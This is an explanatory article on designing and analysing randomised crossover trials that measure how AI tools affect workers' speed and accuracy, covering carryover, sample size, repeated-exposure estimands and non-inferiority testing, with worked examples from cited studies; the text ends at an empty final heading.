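# Randomised crossover trials of AI-assisted work tools

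## What a crossover trial of an AI tool compares

In a randomised crossover trial, every participant works under each of two or more conditions, in a random order. Medical researchers have long used the design to test drugs, and researchers in several fields now use it to test how an AI tool affects the people who use it. Usually, participants do the same kind of work with the tool in one condition and without it in the other. The outcome may be the time a task takes, the share of correct answers, or anything else that matters to whoever must decide about the tool.

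For example, an employer might want to know whether an AI tool saves time for 24 analysts who read reports, find particular figures and enter them in a form. The tool fills in a draft of the form. Each analyst gets two batches of reports. Twelve analysts, chosen at random, do their first batch by hand and their second with the tool, and the other twelve do the reverse. Statisticians call this an AB/BA design, where A is the human-only condition and B is the AI-assisted condition.

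| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AB (12 analysts) | Human-only (A) | AI-assisted (B) |
| BA (12 analysts) | AI-assisted (B) | Human-only (A) |

A period is one stretch of work under one condition, and a sequence is the order in which a person receives the conditions. Random assignment determines only the sequence, since everyone uses the tool at some point. In a parallel-group trial, the more common design in medicine, twelve analysts would work only by hand and the other twelve only with the tool.

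### Each person as their own comparison

People who do the same job differ a great deal in speed and care. If the fastest analyst needs 40 minutes for a report and the slowest needs two hours, a saving of ten minutes is hard to see in a comparison of two separate groups, because one group may contain more slow workers. In a crossover trial, the researcher subtracts each analyst's time with the tool from the same analyst's time without it, then averages the differences. Because a slow analyst is slow in both periods, the subtraction removes the effect of that slowness.

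Bland's teaching notes, *Cross-over trials*, describe an early trial of the drug pronethalol. Twelve patients with angina, a chest pain that comes in attacks, counted their attacks during four weeks on the drug and four weeks on a placebo. The counts ran from 0 to 348. Bland first compares the two sets of counts as if they came from different people, and gets a P value of 0.4. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the treatments had the same effect, so 0.4 is no evidence of a difference. Bland then analyses the same counts in pairs, one pair per patient. Eleven of the twelve patients had fewer attacks on the drug, and the P value falls to 0.006.

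According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial in theory needs only half as many people as a parallel-group trial for the same precision, and usually fewer still, because one person's results tend to vary less than results from different people. Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, separates stable differences between people from variation within one person, and subtracting a person's result under one condition from their result under the other removes only the stable differences. The reduction in participants is therefore smaller for work in which one person's results vary widely, such as when the same analyst takes 40 minutes over one report and two hours over the next.

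### Why the order has to be random

Someone who assembles two identical bookcases will probably build the second one faster, with or without an electric screwdriver. This is a period effect, a change between periods that would occur whichever condition came first. In office work, practice is the obvious cause of a speedup, while fatigue or a harder second batch of tasks slows people down.

Suppose the AI tool saves 20 minutes a batch and practice saves another 10 in the second period. Analysts in sequence AB will appear 30 minutes faster with the tool, because they used it in the second period, after practice. Those in sequence BA will appear only 10 minutes faster with it. The average of the two is 20 minutes, the tool's true effect. If all 24 analysts had started by hand, the estimated saving would have been 30 minutes.

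Using both orders cancels the practice effect. Analysts are assigned to an order by lot to keep the two groups alike in everything else. If they could choose, the enthusiasts might use the tool first and the sceptics last, and the groups would then differ in their attitude to the tool as well as in their order.

Studies that give everyone the same order lose this protection. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 100 heart ultrasound studies unaided, received training on the AI, and then read another 100 with its results in view. The title calls the study randomized, but all five worked in this order, so anything they gained from the first 100 counts in the AI's favour. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, physicians worked on 30 cases with AI first, then on the same cases without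 it three weeks later. The researchers chose this order because they reasoned that any memory of the cases would help the unaided session and make the AI look worse. This order is more cautious, but the size of the bias is still unknown.

The label "crossover" does not guarantee a random sequence. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), which sets out what a report of a crossover trial should contain, cites a review of 72 trial records with that label. In 17 of them, participants had simply been free to change treatment during the trial.

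### Carryover and washout

Carryover is the influence of the condition in an earlier period on the results in a later one. For example, an analyst who starts with the AI tool may notice that it keeps finding the cost figures in an appendix, and then go straight to the appendix when working by hand. The later results would then no longer be a fair sample of the analyst's unaided work.

Having half the people take each order cancels a period effect but not carryover. In the arithmetic above, suppose that analysts who begin with the tool keep 8 minutes of its benefit when they go back to working by hand. Their apparent saving shrinks from 10 minutes to 2, and the average over both sequences falls from 20 to 16. A reader could not detect this error from the average alone.

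Real results can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which 20 students and professionals judged whether security warnings about program code were genuine. Each used two tools, one of which had a language model explain the warnings. The ten who began with the explaining tool classified 52% of warnings correctly with it and 56% with the conventional one. The ten who began with the conventional tool classified 24% correctly with it and 30% with the explaining one. The researchers concluded that the order of the tools had affected accuracy more than the choice of tool. Practice can hardly be the cause, since neither group's accuracy changed much between its first tool and its second. Carryover from the explanations is possible, but if they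 had taught the first group so much, the second group's accuracy should have risen sharply once it got them too. The first group may simply have been better at the task.

The usual precaution is a washout, a gap between the periods in which the influence of the first can fade. In drug trials, the gap gives the body time to clear the first drug. Trials of AI tools have borrowed the practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which people inspected one software requirements document with ChatGPT and a different one without it, a week apart. But a week without a tool does not make people forget useful techniques they learned while using it. Koner notes that a washout removes only biological carryover and not changes in behaviour, and Jiang and Ding (2026), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, likewise list learning and adaptation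 among the effects that can outlast it.

### From rhubarb to radiology

Koner traces the design to agricultural experiments that Liebig and colleagues published in 1847. The James Lind Library's *Crossover tests*, a list of historical trials, includes an older example from medicine, Parry's 1786 comparison of Turkish and English rhubarb on charity patients. It also lists a 1908 book by Rivers on how alcohol and other drugs affect fatigue, which is closer to the study of work, and several papers from the 1930s on drugs for angina. Angina suited the method well. Dwan and colleagues recommend crossover trials for lasting, fairly stable conditions and for treatments with short-lived, reversible effects, because the patient then enters the second period in much the same state as the first. They report that crossover trials made up 22% of the randomised trials that a medical database indexed in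 December 2000, and about 9% of those indexed in December 2012.

Digital platforms have since adopted the design, sometimes calling it "switch-back". It is used with AI tools where people do many similar tasks that can be timed and scored. In medical image reading, for example, *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* had three radiologists each report on 50 X-rays twice, once with AI and once without, in a balanced order. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) analysed 300 patient notes to which 15 participants had assigned standard diagnosis codes. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), five reviewers extracted information from articles on mpox. One programming study, *Using Biometrics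 to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), had each participant complete one task with AI assistance and another without.

The closest real counterpart to the 24 analysts comes from cancer research. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 clinical research staff to find and grade the side effects of immunotherapy in patients' notes, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an AI system's findings to refer to.

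### What sits inside the AI-assisted condition

Unlike a drug trial, which tests a pill of known composition, a crossover trial of an AI tool tests a workflow. The workflow consists of a person, a tool with particular settings, the instructions given to both, and a step at which someone checks the output. Changing any of these can change the result, even if the underlying model stays the same.

In the mpox trial, Ishikane and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the first 10,000 characters of each article and told it to return a summary under fixed headings. They generated each summary once, before the trial, and stored it. Reviewers read the summary and filled in a web form, making the assessments and proposing clinical actions themselves. The articles averaged 3,365 words without references, so at six or seven characters a word, the model received about half of a typical article. The trial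 did not test whether giving the model the whole text would have saved more time or less.

Tests of the software alone suggest the same thing. Gallifant and colleagues' system ran some steps three times and settled disagreements between the runs. When they removed that feature but kept the same model, the system's score for detecting current side effects fell from 0.92 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. *EviStreams* (2026) evaluated AI data extraction for medical reviews across three families of models and found that the definitions of the fields to extract mattered far more than the choice of model. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) measured 87.8% accuracy for a system that first retrieves the relevant passages of a document, against 62.6% for publicly available models given detailed prompts. They work for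 the company that makes the system, so the size of that gap deserves some caution.

How people use the tool is equally part of the condition. The coding tool that Chomutare and colleagues tested suggests five to seven codes for a piece of text, from which the coder chooses. Participants watched a short instruction video first, and the developers froze the software before the trial so that everyone had the same version. If the tool had entered codes by itself, the trial would have tested a different condition, even with the same model.

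The human-only condition needs an equally exact description. Ishikane and colleagues allowed translation software in this condition but no AI tools, which matters because the participants were native Japanese speakers reading English articles. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study wrote their unaided reports in the same interface, with the AI features switched off. For these reasons, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general.

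### What the numbers in a result mean

Gallifant and colleagues estimate that AI assistance saved 2.71 minutes per note, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.53 to 3.89 minutes. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. In practice, a reader can treat the interval as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and even its low end is a saving of about a minute and a half per note.

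The mpox trial's result was less clear. The estimated saving was 7.9 minutes per article, but the interval runs from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the tool made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05. Here it was 0.099, so the result was not significant. The tool may still save time, because the data are compatible with a saving of a quarter of an hour as well as with no saving.

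Which of these numbers matters most depends on the claim. A superiority trial tests whether one condition is better. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new condition is not worse by more than a stated margin, and an equivalence trial tests whether the two differ by less than a margin in either direction. Failing to find a difference does not establish non-inferiority or equivalence. For example, the mpox reviewers' extractions were all correct in both conditions, nine out of nine with the AI summaries and eleven out of eleven without. But a workflow that gets one article in ten wrong would still produce nine correct results in a row about two times in five.

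In their main experiment, Johnson and colleagues compared two versions of their AI tool in a crossover with 24 participants. They could not distinguish the versions by time per warning or by how accurately people judged the warnings, and they describe that result as uninformative rather than as evidence of equivalence.

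## Deciding whether a crossover design fits the question

A crossover trial needs few people, but everyone changes condition partway through. This limits how long anyone uses the tool and lets experience from one period affect the next. Whether the design is suitable despite these limits depends on what the employer or hospital wants to know.

### How many people the design saves

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between a person's results in the two periods. A ρ of 0 means one result does not help predict the other, and a ρ of 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* treats each result as the sum of a stable personal level and random variation from one occasion to the next. If σ² is the total variance of the results, differences in personal level account for ρσ² and the random variation for the remaining (1 − ρ)σ².

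Take a parallel-group trial with N people, half in each condition. The difference between the two group averages has a variance of 4σ²/N. In a crossover with N people, the researcher averages N personal differences instead. The stable levels drop out of the subtraction, which leaves the occasional variation from two periods, so the average has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ²/N. The two trials are equally precise when these variances match, and that happens when

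people in the crossover ÷ people in the parallel-group trial = (1 − ρ)/2

At a within-person correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial needs a quarter as many people as a parallel-group trial, and at 0.8 it needs a tenth. *Interactions between Mediterranean Diet Supplemented with Dairy Foods and the Gut Microbiota* assumed a correlation of 0.5, and so planned for 31 volunteers where a parallel-group trial would have needed about 124.

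For the 24 analysts, the comparison looks like this:

| Correlation ρ | Crossover | Parallel groups with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 analysts, 48 batches | 48 analysts, 48 batches |
| 0.5 | 24 analysts, 48 batches | 96 analysts, 96 batches |
| 0.8 | 24 analysts, 48 batches | 240 analysts, 240 batches |

A crossover trial needs fewer participants than a parallel-group trial partly because each person works twice. The number of batches of work it needs is 1 − ρ times the number a parallel-group trial needs, where ρ is the correlation between the same person's results in the two periods. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the work, and a correlation of 0 saves none.

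People can also drop out between the two sessions of a crossover trial. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), researchers randomised 68 people to label medical images with and without AI, in sessions 28 days apart. Seventeen, a quarter, did not attend the second session. Someone who misses a session has no difference between conditions to include in the average, and the researchers analysed only the 51 who completed both.

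A crossover design is most attractive when participants are scarce. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists each examined 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, producing 5,264 paired comparisons. If the researchers had instead split them into two groups of four, the result would have depended heavily on who was in which group. But because all the pairs come from eight people, they are much better evidence about those eight than about pathologists in general.

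*Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* warns against choosing a crossover only because it needs a smaller sample. A precise estimate has little value if it doesn't answer the question the trial was meant to address.

### Four effects of the same tool

An estimand is the exact effect that a trial sets out to estimate. "The effect of the AI tool" is too vague to be one, because a tool may affect someone differently on the first day and after a month. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four estimands that keep these cases apart. Each compares results at the same moment between two histories of use. For an analyst's fifth batch, with A for a batch by hand and B for a batch with the tool, the histories are:

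| Effect | Histories compared | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Global | BBBBB minus AAAAA | Having the tool all along, against never having it |
| Immediate | AAAAB minus AAAAA | Getting the tool for the first time now |
| Habituation | BBBBB minus AAAAB | Having used the tool before, among people who have it now |
| Skilling | BBBBA minus AAAAA | Losing the tool after using it, against never having had it |

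Suppose the fifth batch takes 100 minutes for analysts who have never had the tool, 110 for those using it for the first time, 75 for those who have used it throughout, and 105 for those who have just lost it. The immediate effect is then 10 extra minutes, and habituation saves 35, so the global effect is a saving of 25 minutes. The skilling effect is 5 extra minutes, a sign that the analysts have become slower at working by hand.

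The global effect alone would hide an early loss that later turns into a gain. Wang and Baiocchi suggest responding to this pattern with realistic training before people use the tool on real decisions, or with an interface that is easier to learn. An early gain that shrinks is harder to interpret, because people may have come to trust the tool too much or may have begun to ignore it. These two problems need different remedies, so the researchers recommend follow-up interviews to find out which one occurred.

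A short AB/BA trial is mainly useful for estimating the immediate effect. In the first period, sequence BA has the tool and sequence AB has never had it, so the difference between them is the immediate effect. In the second period, AB gets the tool for the first time and BA has just lost it, so the difference is the immediate effect minus the skilling effect. The crossover estimate is the average of these two differences. If the immediate effect is the same in both periods, the estimate equals the immediate effect minus half the skilling effect. In the earlier example, a true saving of 20 minutes appeared as 16 because analysts kept 8 minutes of the benefit after losing the tool.

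In an AB/BA trial, no participant has the tool in both periods or goes without it in both, so the trial cannot directly measure habituation from one period to the next or the global effect in the second period. It also cannot separate the skilling effect from the immediate effect without an assumption about how the immediate effect changes over time. Longer periods help a little. If each period lasts a month, the first-period comparison covers a month of getting used to the tool. But a month of use may also have larger effects that persist after the tool is removed than a shorter period would.

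Wang and Baiocchi developed their framework for tools that give a single recommendation and do not change during the trial. They note that large language models fall outside it because their output is free text that depends on the user's prompts and may adapt to the user. The four comparisons still make sense for such a tool, but if the model changes along with the person, habituation includes both changes.

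### How often trials measure changing behaviour

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included at least one person who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of the assistance changed with repeated use or lasted after the assistance ended.

Of the 274 trials, 124 were parallel-group trials of individuals, 65 were crossovers of individuals, 52 randomised single decisions or blocks of decisions, and 11 randomised whole groups of decision-makers. In another 21, everyone worked first without assistance and then with it, so the order was not randomised. About three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, where long-term use is difficult to study.

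Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data. Wang then checked the extracted data by hand and changed the recorded design of 95 trials. Nobody checked the papers that Elicit had screened out, so the counts for the field are approximate, but a few dozen missed trials would not change the finding that most researchers treat the effect of assistance as constant.

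### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a double version of the stepped wedge design that can estimate all four effects. In a stepped wedge trial, groups start an intervention at different times and then keep it, so the treated cells form a wedge on a chart with people as rows and time as columns. The double version adds a second wedge of people who begin with the tool and lose it at different times.

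For a trial with five batches, the researcher draws up ten schedules and randomly assigns analysts to them. In one schedule, analysts have the tool for every batch, and in another they never have it. In four, they get the tool at the second, third, fourth or fifth batch and keep it. In the last four, they have the tool from the start and lose it at one of those points.

Analysts on different schedules can be compared at each batch. At the third, for example, the global effect is the difference in averages between analysts who have had the tool every time and those who have never had it, including those in either group who will switch later. The immediate effect is the difference between analysts who have just received the tool and those who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between analysts who have just received it and those who have always had it. The skilling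 effect is the difference between analysts who have just lost it and those who have never had it.

Finally, the researcher chooses how many people follow each schedule. Wang and Baiocchi derive a "minimax" allocation, which minimises the worst-case expected error of the four estimates. With two batches there are four schedules: AA, AB, BA and BB. Their formula would assign about 8 of 24 analysts to AA, 6 to AB, 4 to BA and 6 to BB. The AA group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it, and the BA group is the smallest because it is used only to estimate the skilling effect.

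The main drawback is lower precision, because these estimates compare different people rather than comparing each person with themselves. With five batches and 24 analysts, most schedules would have only two or three people. Wang and Baiocchi also simulated trials in which people relied increasingly on the algorithm. Their design estimated the average global effect with a smaller typical error than randomising single decisions only when there were enough decision-makers. The threshold was about 175 when past use had a strong influence and about 3,700 when it had a weak one. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. The design therefore suits large organisations, or questions about habituation and skill that simpler designs cannot answer.

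### Parallel groups

A parallel-group trial avoids carryover because nobody changes condition. It can also run for as long as people will tolerate their assignment, so it is the natural choice for estimating the global effect after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi find it more efficient than their own design for that purpose because everyone contributes to the comparison at every point.

A parallel-group trial can also need fewer participants than the table above suggests. If all participants do one batch by hand before randomisation, the researcher can adjust for each person's starting speed. This removes a share ρ² of the variance, so the crossover needs 1/(2(1 + ρ)) times as many people as the parallel-group trial. At a correlation of 0.8, the parallel-group trial then needs about 86 analysts, instead of 240, to match the crossover's 24.

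Parallel groups also suit questions about lasting skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a parallel-group trial of AI that helps people check claims. After a baseline test, participants are randomly assigned to one of four forms of practice. Later, they all judge new claims without the AI. Because everyone takes the same final test, any difference between the groups reflects what they learned in practice, not help they are still getting.

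### Randomising tasks or days

A researcher can randomly assign each task to be done with or without the AI tool, instead of giving each person one long period with it and one without. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with software developers' tasks. Under this design, each person supplies many comparisons, and practice and fatigue affect both conditions about equally. It also suits ordinary jobs, where nobody can prepare two matching batches of work in advance.

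But people switch constantly, and each assisted task may influence the next. Wang and Baiocchi show how large the resulting error can be. For example, an algorithm might be right on 80% of yes-or-no decisions, so following it instead of choosing the opposite answer raises a person's chance of being right from 20% to 80%. If long, constant use led people to follow it on an extra 20% of decisions, their accuracy would rise by 12 percentage points. If a coin flip determines when they get help, they have it only half the time and, in this model, build up only half the extra reliance. The trial then misses 6 of the 12 points, however long it runs. If the algorithm's mistakes lead people to ignore it instead, the same design overstates its benefit.

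Randomising whole days reduces switching between conditions. Everyone in the office might have the tool on Monday and Wednesday and work without it on the other days, with the days chosen at random. This is easier to organise than randomising every report, and nobody works beside a colleague in the other condition. Only 6 of the 274 trials randomised blocks of decisions such as days. The number of days then limits the precision, however. A month has only about 20 working days, and a difficult batch of reports on one of them affects everyone's results at once. People also keep what they learn on Monday when they work without the tool on Tuesday.

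### Switching whole teams

Individual randomisation works badly when colleagues share what they know. An analyst assigned to work without AI may learn from a colleague where the tool keeps finding the cost figures, or may quietly use another AI model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation according to how people influence each other. If people influence only their own teammates, the team should be the unit.

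In a cluster crossover trial, whole teams or sites switch together. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) describes an example with 50 intensive care units. Twenty-five of them used one type of stomach-acid drug for six months and another type for the next six, and the other 25 used the drugs in the opposite order. The design made sense because the number of intensive care units in a country is limited. Each unit served as its own comparison, which recovered some of the precision that researchers lose when they randomise groups instead of individuals. The amount recovered depends on how stable each site's results are over time. If a site's results in one period don't help predict its results in the next, switching has no advantage over keeping each site in one condition.

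In the example, different patients came through the units in each period, so no patient carried the first drug's effect into the second. In an office AI trial, the same analysts usually stay and remember what they learned. A cluster crossover therefore prevents advice from passing between conditions during a period, but does not prevent carryover between periods. Where management will not withdraw a tool once staff have it, an ordinary stepped wedge is possible, because no site has to give the tool up. The analysis must then separate the tool's effect from any other change over time, since more sites have the tool in later months.

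### When early results mislead

A study of two Beijing hospitals illustrates how much can change after a short trial would have ended. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues analysed 185,044 CT reports. Both hospitals had introduced AI that finds lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. The researchers measured how much junior radiologists' drafting time for chest reports changed after the AI was introduced, then subtracted the change for scans of other parts of the body, where the AI played no role.

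At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the AI saved 0.70 minutes per report in the first year and 2.66 minutes in the second. A trial limited to the first year would have found about a quarter of the later saving. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, drafting took 0.90 minutes longer in the first year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 minutes faster to 2.08 minutes slower. That hospital adopted the AI later and has no second-year figures.

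Liu and colleagues conclude that AI may slow radiologists at first, while they adapt, and save time later, but the slowdown and the saving happened at different hospitals. The pooled increase of 0.86 minutes probably reflects a change in the mix of hospitals as well as the AI. Anzhen, where chest reports took longer to begin with, supplied about a fifth of the chest reports before the AI arrived and three quarters of them afterwards. The hospitals also did not adopt the AI at random, and the pandemic began partway through the study.

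Anzhen's figures are still a good reason to distrust a short trial, and they may understate the problem. Liu and colleagues left out the first months after each installation, when staff were still getting the system to work smoothly, and an AB/BA trial with two weeks in each condition would measure that stage.

Short trials can also overstate a tool's benefit. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity. AI assistance raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments. The estimates for companies (0.19) and open-source projects (0.01) did not differ significantly from zero. Results did not differ significantly between studies that compared people with themselves and those that compared them with others, but 14 studies are too few to rule out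 a difference. Laboratory tasks are usually shorter and more self-contained than real programming, so a well-run crossover on such tasks may give a precise estimate that does not hold at work.

### When not to use a simple crossover

A simple crossover fits when the tool's effect appears quickly and mostly disappears once the tool is removed, and when the decision depends on that short-term effect. Researchers should choose another design when learning cannot be undone or when the question is about long-run use.

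*Crossover trials* is stricter, and advises against a crossover wherever carryover is possible. That would rule out almost every crossover trial of AI tools, since people nearly always learn something from using them. A more practical approach is to estimate beforehand, ideally from a small pilot, how much of the benefit people would keep after losing the tool. Half of that amount enters the result as error, and an error of 4 minutes matters little for a saving of 20 minutes but a great deal for a saving of 5. Researchers have to make this judgement before the trial, because statistical tests run afterwards are too weak to detect carryover reliably.

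An employer who wants the tool to clear a three-week backlog can reasonably run a crossover trial with the 24 analysts. To find out what the tool will save next year, or whether the analysts can still find the figures without it, the employer should randomise people to work for months either with the tool or without it. If colleagues share advice freely, the employer should randomise whole teams instead.

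## Choosing between superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

The employer with a three-week backlog wants the AI tool to save time, but saving time is little use if many of the figures on the forms are wrong. The tool therefore has to be faster than working by hand, but it doesn't have to be more accurate, only not noticeably less accurate. Researchers test these two claims differently. They have to choose the tests before the trial, because the choice affects how many people they need and what they can conclude.

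### The hypotheses

Researchers reject a null hypothesis in favour of an alternative only if the data would be surprising under the null, so whatever they hope to show has to be the alternative. Let θ be the true average benefit of the AI-assisted condition over the human-only condition, so a positive θ favours the tool. For accuracy, θ is the percentage of figures correct with the tool minus the percentage correct by hand. For time, it is the minutes taken by hand minus the minutes taken with the tool. Let Δ be the margin, the largest difference that would still be acceptable in practice.

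| Framework | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | θ ≤ 0: the tool is no better | θ > 0: the tool is better |
| Non-inferiority | θ ≤ −Δ: the tool is worse by at least the margin | θ > −Δ: the tool is not worse by as much as the margin |
| Equivalence | θ ≤ −Δ or θ ≥ Δ: the conditions differ by at least the margin | −Δ < θ < Δ: they differ by less than the margin |

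Researchers usually assess superiority with a two-sided test of the null hypothesis θ = 0, so that they can also detect a tool that makes the work worse.

Researchers can answer all three questions from one confidence interval. *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), uses a 95% interval throughout. For superiority the whole interval must lie above 0, for non-inferiority above −Δ, and for equivalence between −Δ and Δ. Each rule limits the risk of a false conclusion to 2.5%. Outside drug regulation, many researchers test equivalence with two one-sided tests at 5%, which amounts to using a 90% interval.

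Suppose the employer sets a margin of 1 percentage point for accuracy. These are some of the results the trial could produce:

| 95% interval for the benefit in accuracy (percentage points) | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −0.3 to 1.2 | No | Yes | No |
| −0.6 to 0.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.9 to −0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1.4 to 0.1 | No | No | No |

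With the interval from −0.9 to −0.1, the tool counts as non-inferior and even equivalent, although the analysts are almost certainly less accurate with it. That conclusion is right if a loss smaller than the 1-point margin really doesn't matter. With the interval from −1.4 to 0.1, the employer has not shown superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. The difference is not significant, but the loss could be larger than the margin.

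### Why a non-significant difference does not show sameness

Many researchers would report that last result as "no significant difference in accuracy" and then treat accuracy as unchanged. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is the standard warning against this. Its example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100, which left them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

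A P value above 0.05 can mean that the difference is small or that the trial is too small to detect it. In a trial with two analysts, even a very bad tool would rarely produce a statistically significant loss of accuracy. If a non-significant result counted as proof of no difference, the easiest way to prove a tool safe would be to test it on as few people as possible. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) makes the general point that a conventional P value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

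The mistake can also hide a benefit. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise this because most of the trials looked negative on their own.

The mpox trial by Ishikane and colleagues has the same weakness on time, its primary outcome. They chose a superiority framework and planned 20 tasks, which they calculated would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute saving, but the times varied more than they had assumed. Their interval for the saving, −1.5 to 17.3 minutes, implies a standard error of about 4.8 minutes. The trial therefore had only about a 55% chance of finding a significant result if the tool truly saved 10 minutes, and about a 38% chance if it saved 7.9 minutes, their own estimate. The researchers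 acknowledge that the trial may have been too small.

Their interval also shows why researchers have to fix the framework in advance. It lies entirely above −2 minutes, so the tool would count as non-inferior on time with a margin of 2 minutes, but anyone who set that margin now would be choosing it after seeing the 1.5. EMA considers it rarely acceptable to turn a superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial once it has started, partly because this is often an attempt to rescue a failed trial. Moving from non-inferiority to superiority is easier to defend because it only means reducing the margin to zero, but EMA wants researchers to plan that in advance too.

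### Perfect scores in a small trial

Ishikane and colleagues had no difference in accuracy to test because every extraction was correct in both conditions. Their abstract reports "no observed loss of accuracy", which is true of those 20 tasks. In their conclusion, they go further and credit the reviewers with "maintaining perfect data accuracy" while saving time. This is a claim about quality in general, and they had set no margin for testing it.

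An exact confidence interval shows how little the nine correct extractions with AI can establish. If the true accuracy is p, the chance of nine correct answers in a row is p⁹. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p⁹ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/9) ≈ 0.66

The same calculation gives 0.72 for the eleven without AI, so the results are compatible with a true accuracy of 66% with the AI summaries and 72% without them.

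A non-inferiority claim concerns the difference between the conditions, and that difference is no more certain. Newcombe's method, a common way to calculate an interval for a difference between two percentages, gives an interval from 30 percentage points worse with AI to 26 points better. The trial would support non-inferiority only for someone willing to accept a loss of about 30 points.

Even these limits understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 20 tasks as independent. Five people did four tasks each, and a reviewer who is careful on one task is likely to be careful on the others. In the extreme case, where each person is either always right or always wrong, each condition contains at most five independent results, and five correct out of five has a lower limit of 48%.

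The scoring was also coarse. One specialist, the first author, judged whether each summary conveyed the article's intended meaning, without knowing which condition it came from. Blinding removes one source of bias, but a yes-or-no score on which everybody gets full marks cannot distinguish a good workflow from a slightly worse one.

The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a useful shortcut for planning. If no errors occur in n cases, a 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. To rule out an error rate above 2%, researchers would need about 150 independent articles without a mistake.

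### Matching the framework to the claim

Superiority on quality is the right test when a tool's maker claims that it improves the quality of work. For example, if a hospital buys software to find side effects that staff overlook, evidence that staff do no worse with it does not justify buying it.

Most tools for office work are meant to save effort. For these, researchers should test non-inferiority on quality and superiority on time, and recommend the tool only if it passes both tests. This is the natural design for the 24 analysts, and it would have suited the mpox trial. Because the tool must pass both tests, researchers don't have to correct for running two, but a good tool is more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the two results are independent, it has an 81% chance of passing both.

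An equivalence trial is appropriate when people will use the outputs interchangeably, or when a shift in the outcome in either direction does damage. For example, where diagnosis codes determine hospital payments, a hospital would overcharge if an AI tool led coders to record more severe diagnoses, and undercharge if it led them to record milder ones. Equivalence is also appropriate if the 24 analysts' figures feed a statistical series that goes back ten years, because a shift in the recorded costs would look like a change in the economy, even if the new figures were better.

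There are good reasons not to test for equivalence anywhere else. A large improvement fails an equivalence test. In the table of possible results, the interval from 0.2 to 1.6 points shows that the tool makes analysts more accurate, but the tool fails the test because the gain may exceed the margin. A manager who reads only that the researchers "could not show equivalence" might well reject the tool. Smaller improvements can go unreported. If analysts get 3% of figures wrong by hand and 2.3% wrong with the tool, the tool prevents almost a quarter of the errors, but with a margin of 1 point the trial may report only that the two conditions are equivalent.

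Most employers and hospitals want to know whether a tool makes the work worse, which is a one-sided question. Medical researchers seem to ask mostly one-sided questions too. In *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials*, Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues (2012) found 167 non-inferiority trials and only 42 equivalence trials, excluding studies that compare how the body absorbs two versions of a drug.

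### What evidence synthesis projects test

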